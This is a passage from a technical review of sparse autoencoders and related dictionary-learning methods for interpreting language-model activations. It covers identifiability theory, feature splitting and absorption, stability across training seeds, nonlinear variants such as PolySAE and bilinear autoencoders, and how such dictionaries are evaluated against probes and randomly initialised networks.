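On Gemma, the FISTA codes beat the SAE codes on all eight data sets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. The average margin over raw activations was only 0.17 points on each model, or about 14 of the 8,000 test examples for Pythia. These results show little more than that sparse coding with a learned dictionary preserves the information about these labels.

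None of these tests withheld a combination of concepts during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public data set of natural text that withholds one, so the large advantage sparse coding had on artificial data remains untested on language.

### When only one dictionary fits

Sparsity can single out the right dictionary, provided that the data are varied enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong version of this. Their theorem assumes that:

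- every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k of n directions, with nonnegative feature values
- W doesn't shrink any list with up to 2k nonzero values too much, which is half of the restricted isometry property
- every set of k features occurs together, with values varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all

Any other dictionary that meets the second condition and describes every activation vector exactly must allow at least k active latents per input. If it has n directions, it needs more than k on some inputs, and if it has fewer than n, it needs at least 2k.

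Peng and colleagues give the analogy of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would shorten the daily description, but describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk are more efficient when the person needs to describe both the combination and its parts.

The third condition is hard to meet. Texts about poodles are always about dogs, so "poodle" never occurs without "dog", and many combinations of unrelated topics will be missing from any finite collection of text. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the unique dictionary.

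A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let qᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary with p latents whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every feature with

qᵢ ≥ C (qₚ₊₁ + qₚ₊₂ + … + qₙ)

for some constant C. The sum is the total frequency of the features for which the dictionary has no room. As p grows, the sum shrinks, so a larger dictionary recovers more of the most common features. This theorem requires the right number of active latents, and each feature must sometimes occur without any given other one.

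Only a small number of features are guaranteed to be recovered. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, that number grows as the square root of the number of latents, so going from 4,096 latents to 131,072 raises it less than sixfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features than the guarantee covers.

### Feature splitting

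Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the number of latents available. In their explanation, the features might be "pet", "dog" and "cat", where every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and the latent activates for every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent activates for pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent, so the general "pet" latent should return.

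They found this pattern in SAEs trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors. For dictionaries of three sizes, the table shows how often the latent closest to "starts with the letter a" activated on texts starting with each of four longer prefixes.

| Latents | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
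| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing cases, and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a". But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones. So in this example, splitting may have come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

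Splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data with only two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, because the extra latents can encode where a point lies in its cloud. The theorems of Peng and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that activations are exact sparse sums of features, without this scatter.

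The opposite error, merging features that often occur together, tends to happen in small dictionaries. In a Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these meanings.

### Feature absorption

The earlier example of feature absorption, in which the latent for "animal" stays silent on dogs, is the extreme case of a gradual trade-off. Suppose again that feature 2 ("dog") occurs only when feature 1 ("animal") does. The two latents can take the values

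z₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and z₂ = f₂

with the directions w₁ and w₂ + δw₁. The reconstruction is

(f₁ − δf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ + δw₁) = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂

which is exact for every δ, while the total value of the latents falls from f₁ + f₂ to f₁ + (1 − δ)f₂. An L1 penalty therefore favours a larger δ. If both features have strength 1, absorption is complete at δ = 1.

Shi and colleagues describe a case of this in Gemma-2-2B. One latent activated on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which had a separate latent in the SAE. When they removed the "short" latent's contribution, the model's preference for S over other letters as the first letter dropped sharply. No other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the latent along the direction for S, so the "short" latent also encoded that the word begins with S.

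A larger dictionary does not necessarily prevent absorption. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, in which a large enough dictionary has latents that activate for the parent and for each child. But they assume that a child's value can exceed its parent's by any factor. Then for any positive δ, f₁ − δf₂ is sometimes negative, so it cannot be a latent and the construction above fails. If "animal" is always at least as strong as "dog", absorption remains possible with any number of latents.

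### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based embedding model from Nvidia. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7.

The first prediction was that features in a small dictionary persist in all larger ones. In each model's dictionary of 4,096 directions, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nvidia) of the directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the texts that activate them instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

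They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different texts would share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and the share was usually close to zero. Principal components are a rather easy baseline to beat, because they can rotate freely when the data vary about equally in several directions.

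The last prediction was about hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level, latents matched the labels best, on average, in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so dictionaries did not lose general categories as they grew.

These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely, but weaker evidence that the recovered directions are the true features. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and any structure in the data that SAEs tend to pick up would also persist. The 70% figure covers about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary, and does not show whether the other 98% would reappear in another run. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, whose final vectors may be organized differently from the inner layers of a language model.

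### Different seeds give different latents

Training usually starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If an SAE found the network's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order with different seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the two latents was at least 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs using only the directions.

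| Study | Network | Latents | Share that reappears with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,000 | 75% |

Shi and colleagues report an even higher figure, 94%, for two dictionaries with 3,072 latents. The studies differ in several ways, but dictionary size probably explains part of the spread. When Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of latents, larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of them. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

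A latent that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

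Unstable latents contribute less to the reconstruction on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. To allow for this difference in frequency, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still degraded the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

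The recovery principle could explain much of this. If common features are easiest to recover, different runs should find the same common features but different rare ones. As the dictionary grows, the number of shared latents could then rise even as the percentage shared falls. Thirty percent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000, while 42% of 33,000 is about 14,000, although these figures come from different networks.

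Gerasimov and colleagues offer a further explanation for the disagreement on the rest. The unstable directions from one run together span roughly the same subspace as those from another, so the runs may represent the same information along different axes. In the earlier example with four features in two neurons, sparsity was enough to identify the correct axes because only one feature was active at a time. If the activations filled the plane evenly in all directions, every rotation of the dictionary would be equally sparse, and which one training found would depend on the seed. More latents or a better solver would then not help determine which directions are right. It is unclear how many unstable latents this explains, because the subspace covers around 60% of the layer's effective dimensions, and two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance.

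Combining several training runs can make a dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the directions that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. But this training shifted some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction even though another run would learn different ones.

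## Autoencoders that reconstruct activations nonlinearly

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, doubling a latent's value doubles its contribution to the reconstruction, whichever other latents are active. With a nonlinear decoder, a latent's contribution can follow a curve as its value grows, and the joint contribution of two latents can differ from the sum of their separate contributions.

If a network's activations have curves or interactions of this kind, the model h = Wf, with one direction per feature, is wrong for them. It is hard to tell a real curve or interaction from one that only helps the autoencoder fit.

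### Features on circles and other curves

The best-known candidates are cyclic. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, along with curves for ages and temperatures and a curved surface for colours. When they gradually moved activation vectors from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so position on the curve affects the model's output.

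A weighted sum can still reconstruct a circle. Suppose a day at angle θ has the activation vector (cos θ, sin θ). Four nonnegative latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every such vector exactly, with at most two active at a time. An SAE can also tile the circle, with each latent covering one arc. If only one latent may be active at a time, the average squared error is about 5% of the vector's squared length with 8 evenly spaced latents and 0.6% with 24. Because finer tiles keep lowering the loss slightly, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that SAEs may use latents for tiling that could have represented rarer features.

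Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, using many partly redundant latents that each respond to a stretch of the curve. They point out that an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the curve, so the only problem is that single latents don't reveal it. On artificial data, they recovered the curves afterwards by grouping latents that tend to be active together.

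Curved features therefore don't prove that the reconstruction map must be nonlinear, but they do make individual latents awkward to use. For example, adding Wednesday's and Thursday's vectors gives a vector that points midway between the two days but is 1.8 times too long to lie on the circle. Tiling may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, since rotating the tiles around the circle doesn't change the loss.

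Fragmented latents can have other causes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches. A latent for grass, for example, was often inactive in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activated instead. Mencattini and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which treats patches as unrelated and would stay the same if they were shuffled. Their remedy estimates part of each patch's code from its neighbours and encodes the rest locally.

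With TopK SAEs, this raised the average score for detecting labelled image classes from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score, though reconstruction mostly got worse. The remedy keeps a linear reconstruction map, so the result is evidence that SAEs can fragment concepts for reasons that a nonlinear map would not address.

### PolySAE and interactions between latents

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, are mainly interested in meanings that arise from combinations. Their example is "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE can represent with a latent of its own or with separate latents for "star" and "coffee". A separate latent hides the parts, while the sum of the two parts looks the same as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE adds products of latents to the reconstruction:

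ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼqᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ

Here aᵢ is the usual direction of latent i, qᵢⱼ is the vector that latents i and j contribute jointly, and tᵢⱼₖ is the corresponding vector for three latents. Training also sets the scalars λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

Take three neurons and two latents, z₁ for "star" along (1, 0, 0) and z₂ for "coffee" along (0, 1, 0). Let their product contribute along (0, 0, 1), so that

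ĥ = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂)

When only one latent is active, at strength 1, the third neuron is 0. When both are active at strength 1, the output is (1, 1, 1), and when both are at half strength, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). A weighted sum of two latents cannot reproduce these outputs. For the three patterns at full strength, the best fit gives each latent a third entry of 1/3, which leaves the third neuron off by 1/3 every time.

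An ordinary SAE with a third latent along (0, 0, 1) would fit all these vectors exactly, but that latent could vary independently of the other two. PolySAE requires the third neuron to equal the product z₁z₂ on every input. This requirement limits how well PolySAE solves the problem that motivated it. A review that gives a cup of coffee five stars might activate the same two latents, and the reconstruction would then include the Starbucks contribution. Only a difference in activation strength or another latent could prevent this.

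### Keeping the products affordable

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Storing a separate vector of 768 numbers for each pair would take about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE instead computes a shorter list of weighted sums of the latents, s = Uᵀz, and uses it for all three terms. For GPT-2 Small, s has 768 entries. The quadratic term squares the first 64 of them, multiplies each square by a learned output vector and adds up the results. The cubic term does the same with cubes. These additions increase the parameter count by only about 3%.

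Squaring a sum produces the interactions. For one entry of s and two active latents,

(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² = u₁²z₁² + u₂²z₂² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂

The last term is the interaction. The first two terms depend on one latent each, so they bend that latent's path even when it is active alone. To get the pure product of the worked example, the model needs a second squared sum with the opposite sign:

(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂

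PolySAE can learn such a cancellation, but nothing in its design requires one.

PolySAE uses the same encoder as an ordinary SAE, so it has the limits of a one-pass encoder, and product terms can add to them. If the product in the example contributed along (1, 0, 0) instead, the first neuron's activation would be z₁ + z₁z₂. To recover z₁, the encoder would have to divide by 1 + z₂, which a weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot do.

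### PolySAE against matched SAEs

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs, with 16,384 latents and 64 of them active, on four language models. They used the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs for each model. They then trained classifiers on a few latents to detect labels such as a text's topic, language or sentiment. The table gives the average F1 score over the three designs and six data sets. The scores for five latents are the scores for one latent plus the reported gains.

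| Language model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With one latent, PolySAE leads by about eight points on average. With five latents, it keeps its lead on the Pythia models, but the lead shrinks to four points on GPT-2 and almost disappears on Gemma. For the TopK design on Gemma, the ordinary SAE is ahead by seven points. Much of PolySAE's benefit on GPT-2 and Gemma therefore seems to come from concentrating information about a label in one latent.

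It is less clear that the product terms cause the improvement. PolySAE includes the ordinary SAE as a special case, so if interactions were an important part of the activations, one would expect it to reconstruct them better. But its squared error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. Substituting its reconstructions into the language model preserved predictions about as well as substituting the ordinary SAE's.

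PolySAE also requires the columns of U to be perpendicular and of length 1, which affects the linear term as well. On GPT-2, this constraint raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9. All the versions compared had product terms, so the result does not show how a linear map with the same constraint would perform.

Koromilas and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the strength of the interaction between two latents was almost unrelated to how often they occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). They report a correlation of 0.82 for ordinary SAEs, but that figure uses the covariance of the latents' values, which naturally follows co-occurrence, so the comparison is not very informative.

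They also had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 interacting pairs of latents on how well example texts that activated both latents matched a combination of their meanings. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. It is hard to tell whether 12% is high without scores for pairs that do not interact, because texts that activate two latents will often combine their meanings anyway.

The steering test also leaves open whether GPT-2 uses the products. For 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word became more likely. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the test added only the linear directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the interaction vector qᵢⱼ, so the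 result is evidence only that PolySAE learned useful linear directions.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the nonlinearity in the encoder instead. Each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the activations:

zᵢ = (lᵢ·h)(rᵢ·h)

If lᵢ and rᵢ are the same vector w, the latent zᵢ is the squared projection (w·h)². The model reconstructs the matrix of all pairwise products of activations, H = hhᵀ, rather than h itself. Its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, Ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢlᵢrᵢᵀ, so the reconstruction is linear in the latents.

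For a layer of 1,024 neurons, H has about a million entries. Training can avoid writing them out, because the squared error equals

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖h‖⁴, where Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ)

and every part of this comes from ordinary products of the weights, latents and activations.

Dooms and Gauderis list three ways bilinear latents differ from ReLU latents: they have the same value for h and −h, they can be negative, and they have no sharp cutoff below which they are zero. In the one-neuron example h = f₁ − f₂, the square h² equals 1 whichever feature is on, so a bilinear latent merges the two features that a pair of ReLUs separates. This helps if both ends of a direction represent one concept, but loses information if they represent unrelated features. Multiplying h by a second weighted sum whose sign is known, instead of by itself, would restore the distinction.

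Sums of squares can respond to a whole curved feature. If the days of the week lie on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1, the latent

z = (w₁·h)² + (w₂·h)²

has the same value for every day. No weighted sum can do this unless its weights in that plane are zero. The latent's value does not say which day it is, but its two directions define the plane, and projecting h onto that plane gives the day.

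In the 2025 study, Dooms and Gauderis trained bilinear autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. They combined latents that interacted strongly and plotted activations in the three most important directions of each combination. Most concepts were mainly linear, but roughly half of about 50 combinations also showed curved or clustered structure. In one, the first digits of years formed a circle. They judged this structure by eye, and the published plots are the most interesting of those they inspected.

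The follow-up paper *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three types of latent on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Atomic latents use one product each, composite latents combine a limited number of products (about 16 on average), and the third type can combine any number. At every layer tested, the third type reconstructed best and atomic latents worst, as one would expect from their relative flexibility.

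At most layers, bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the products better than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. However, bilinear latents have no cutoff that sets them to exactly zero, so the two codes were not equally sparse.

Five directions captured most of the structure of a typical composite latent. The unlimited latents mostly spread over nearly all available directions. Low-dimensional latents thus appeared only when the design required them, so they are weak evidence that the network's own features are low-dimensional.

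The individual latents also depended on training choices. They agreed by 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they encouraged sparsity, but the subspaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when sparsity levels were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so it is unknown whether the network uses these latents.

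### Claflin's identity and integration features

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that a layer stores both which concepts are present ("identity") and how they combine ("integration"). "Surprise" combined with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, while combined with "diagnosis" it suggests anxiety. Claflin's model starts from a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents and adds two further parts to its reconstruction. One is another weighted sum of the latents. The other starts from the products of pairs,

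½ [(Σᵢ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢzᵢ)²] = Σ_{i<j} (vᵢzᵢ)(vⱼzⱼ)

where each vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers and the formula applies to each entry of the list separately. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only interactions, so this term does not bend the path of a single latent as PolySAE's quadratic term does. A small network then turns the result into a contribution to the activations.

Claflin trained all the parts together on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using five million tokens. The reconstruction error was 0.162, 41% lower than the 0.275 for an SAE. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper also gives a loss of 0.136 for a separately trained TopK SAE, apparently on a different measure.

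Claflin substituted the reconstructions into the language model and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. The table shows how much each addition reduced this change.

| Addition to the SAE | Reduction in disturbance |
|---|---|
| Linear part | 50.9% |
| Nonlinear part | 8.6% |
| Both parts | 51.9% |

Adding the nonlinear part to the linear part improves the result by only one percentage point. The linear part is a weighted sum of the same latents, and two weighted sums add up to another weighted sum, so an ordinary SAE could absorb it into its dictionary. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence for nonlinear integration, and may come from how the extra weights changed training.

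Claflin also looked for individual integration features in an earlier version, which added the new parts to an already trained SAE. A second SAE split the nonlinear part into 7,500 latents, and Claflin changed the value of the latent that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. The effect on the model's word preferences depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027), while a latent insensitive to both showed no such pattern. This is only modest evidence, because the latent was picked from thousands. Claflin reports that the integration features remain largely opaque. Their strongest activations were often on words such as "that" or on punctuation.

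The three designs place the nonlinearity in different parts of the model:

| Model | From activations to latents | From latents to reconstruction | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Weighted sums, then a ReLU, threshold or TopK | Weighted sum | h |
| PolySAE | Same as the SAE | Weighted sum plus products of two and three latents | h |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Products of two weighted sums | Weighted sum | Products of two activations |
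| Claflin's model | Same as a TopK SAE | Weighted sum plus a network fed with products of pairs | h |

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong latents

The main objection to flexible reconstruction maps is that they can fit well with latents that are not the network's features. Suppose a map g reconstructs h perfectly from latents z. For any invertible function φ, the map g(φ⁻¹(z′)) also reconstructs h perfectly from the new latents z′ = φ(z), as Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. φ can be any invertible function if the reconstruction map is unrestricted, but a linear reconstruction map requires φ to be linear too, and sparsity can then often rule out the alternatives.

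Even if the true latents are known to be statistically independent, they cannot be recovered from arbitrary nonlinear mixtures. Ahuja and colleagues credit this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), among others. Independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent variables from mixtures of them, does work for linear mixtures under fairly mild conditions.

For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and we rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. Because the joint distribution is rotationally symmetric, the rotated variables are also independent standard normals. But each now mixes z₁ and z₂ in proportions that change with distance, and a suitable nonlinear map can reconstruct h equally well from either pair.

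If the map is flexible enough, even a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations without finding meaningful features. For example, a single winding curve could pass close to every activation vector in the data, with one latent recording the position along it. Each input would then have one active latent and almost no reconstruction error, but the latent would do little more than identify the input. Overly strong probes raise the same problem, because the map performs the computation that one wants to attribute to the network.

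### What limits on degree and rank can fix

PolySAE rules out the winding curve. A single latent's path is a cubic polynomial, which bends only a few times and stays within three dimensions, and the encoder is too simple to compute a serial number. More generally, Ahuja and colleagues prove that limiting the degree can remove all the nonlinear ambiguity. They assume that the true map and the learned map are both polynomials of the same degree, that the latents vary freely enough to fill a region of their space, and that each term of the true polynomial has a separate effect on the data. The learned latents must then be

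ẑ = Az + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c.

Their argument is easiest to follow with one latent and degree two. If both maps fit the same data, ẑ and ẑ² must each be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, which exceeds that limit. So ẑ must be a rescaled and shifted version of z.

The matrix A still leaves a serious ambiguity, because even the presence of an interaction depends on it. In the earlier example, the third neuron held the product z₁z₂. Replace the latents by y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then

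z₁z₂ = (y₁² − y₂²)/2

In the new description the latents do not interact, and each follows its own curve. Both descriptions have degree two and fit equally well. Sparsity is a reason to prefer the first if z₁ and z₂ usually occur separately, because a single active z corresponds to two nonzero y values.

Low rank and perpendicular columns do not remove this ambiguity in PolySAE. Rotating the latents and U in the same way leaves s = Uᵀz unchanged and keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1, so the reconstruction stays the same at any rank. The low rank makes all pairs share 64 output vectors, which stops the model from fitting a separate correction to each pair. As in an ordinary SAE, the encoder's nonnegative, sparse output determines which rotated set of latents the model uses.

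The theorem's conditions also fail for large dictionaries. With 768 neurons, the terms of a general quadratic polynomial can all have separate effects only if there are at most 37 latents, but PolySAE uses 16,384. And if only 64 latents are active at a time, the latent values do not fill a region of the 16,384-dimensional space. Proving uniqueness would require a theorem that uses sparsity, like those of Peng and colleagues for linear reconstruction.

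Restricting the degree can also exclude real features. A polynomial curve in one latent cannot trace a circle, because the squares of its two coordinates would have to sum to a constant, and their highest powers cannot cancel. PolySAE therefore still needs at least two latents to represent the circular arrangement of the days of the week.

Ahuja and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity can be removed with a different kind of data, in which one latent is fixed throughout part of the data while the others vary freely. Requiring one learned latent to stay constant on that part identifies the true latent, up to scale and shift, if the theorem's other conditions hold. For a language model, researchers can hold a property of the text fixed, such as the day it mentions, but they would already have to know that the network stores this property as one of its features.

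## Evidence from trained language models

Because the true features of a trained language model are unknown, researchers rely on four kinds of indirect test.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a classifier predicts a human label from the latents | The latents carry information about the label | Whether the network stores or uses that property |
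| Reconstruction: the latents reproduce the activations, and the model predicts almost as well with the copy | The code preserves most of what the activations contain | Whether the directions are the network's own |
| Description: a short text predicts when a latent is active | The latent follows a recognisable pattern in the input | Whether the network learned the pattern or inherited it from the text |
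| Intervention: changing a latent changes the output as expected | The direction affects the output | Whether the network normally uses the direction that way |

Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims, since claims near the top require intervening and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

### From 512 neurons to whole models

In an influential early test, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons in the MLP block of a one-layer transformer language model. The MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that passes weighted sums of each token's vector through a nonlinear function. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

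The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues studied one with 4,096 latents in most detail and argued that its typical latent was interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Because the SAE was trained only on activations, the latents' effects on the model's output provided a separate check. Several latents had specific effects on the output and did not correspond to any single neuron.

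Bricken and colleagues chose a one-pass encoder partly because it is weak. They worried that stronger methods of dictionary learning might recover features that the model cannot access, since exact sparse recovery is computationally hard and an MLP block surely doesn't perform it. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP block, so it should be about as good at separating features. On this view, the amortisation gap is only partly a defect, because the next layer may also be unable to recover a value that only a solver can recover. The argument is more convincing for a one-layer model than for a large one, because a deep network can refine an estimate over many layers.

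SAEs now cover most of the inside of much larger models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them for every layer of Alibaba's open models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In each layer, they covered the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream (a running total to which every block adds its output). For Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Vafaii and colleagues used a larger dictionary, with 524,288 latents, for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

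The Qwen3 results show why reconstruction needs more than one measure. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance that the SAEs explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activations. The sparser codes therefore leave out some information that accounts for little variance but is useful to the model. For attention outputs, SAEs with dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than those with 16,000.

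He and colleagues also looked for latents that were active while the model refused to help with hacking, then amplified them on other requests, both harmful and harmless. Amplifying selected latents steered the models towards refusing. However, the test counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the latents came from the text of a refusal, so they could represent either the wording of an apology or a decision to refuse.

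*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main focus over the past year from the complete decomposition of models into components to work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that is not stated in their output.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

If latents match the concepts that a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. The advantage should be greatest when labelled data are poor, because a probe on raw activations has to fit thousands of weights to those data, whereas a classifier that uses latents might need only one or two.

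*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers trained on SAE latents on 113 classification tasks under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. These classifiers beat ordinary probes on some individual tasks. However, adding them to a set of ordinary methods and picking the best method for each task brought no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone. The latents also seemed useful for finding mislabelled examples and spurious correlations, but simple methods without an SAE did about as well.

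The result agrees with the later comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which SAE codes did not beat raw activations on Gemma or Pythia. It is stronger evidence against the SAEs of the time as detectors than against the idea of a dictionary. A code computed from the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the activations do, and a one-pass encoder loses some of that information. A probe can also combine several features to fit whatever boundary the label requires. So even a dictionary with correct directions could lose to a probe on a particular label, although it would probably win more often when examples are scarce.

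### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A good description is evidence of a learned feature only if an untrained network would not yield one just as good. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions used the weights from before training. For others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either randomized the word embeddings too or kept the trained ones.

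A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. It then used the description to predict whether the tokens marked in a set of texts activated the latent. In the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The prediction scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

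Heap and colleagues suggest that this structure comes from the text. Each word is rare and has a consistent vector, and a random network may largely preserve that pattern. An SAE can then find a latent that activates on one word, and a description that names the word will score very well. The latents of random networks did tend to activate on only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The average description score doesn't show this difference because a simple latent can score as well as an abstract one.

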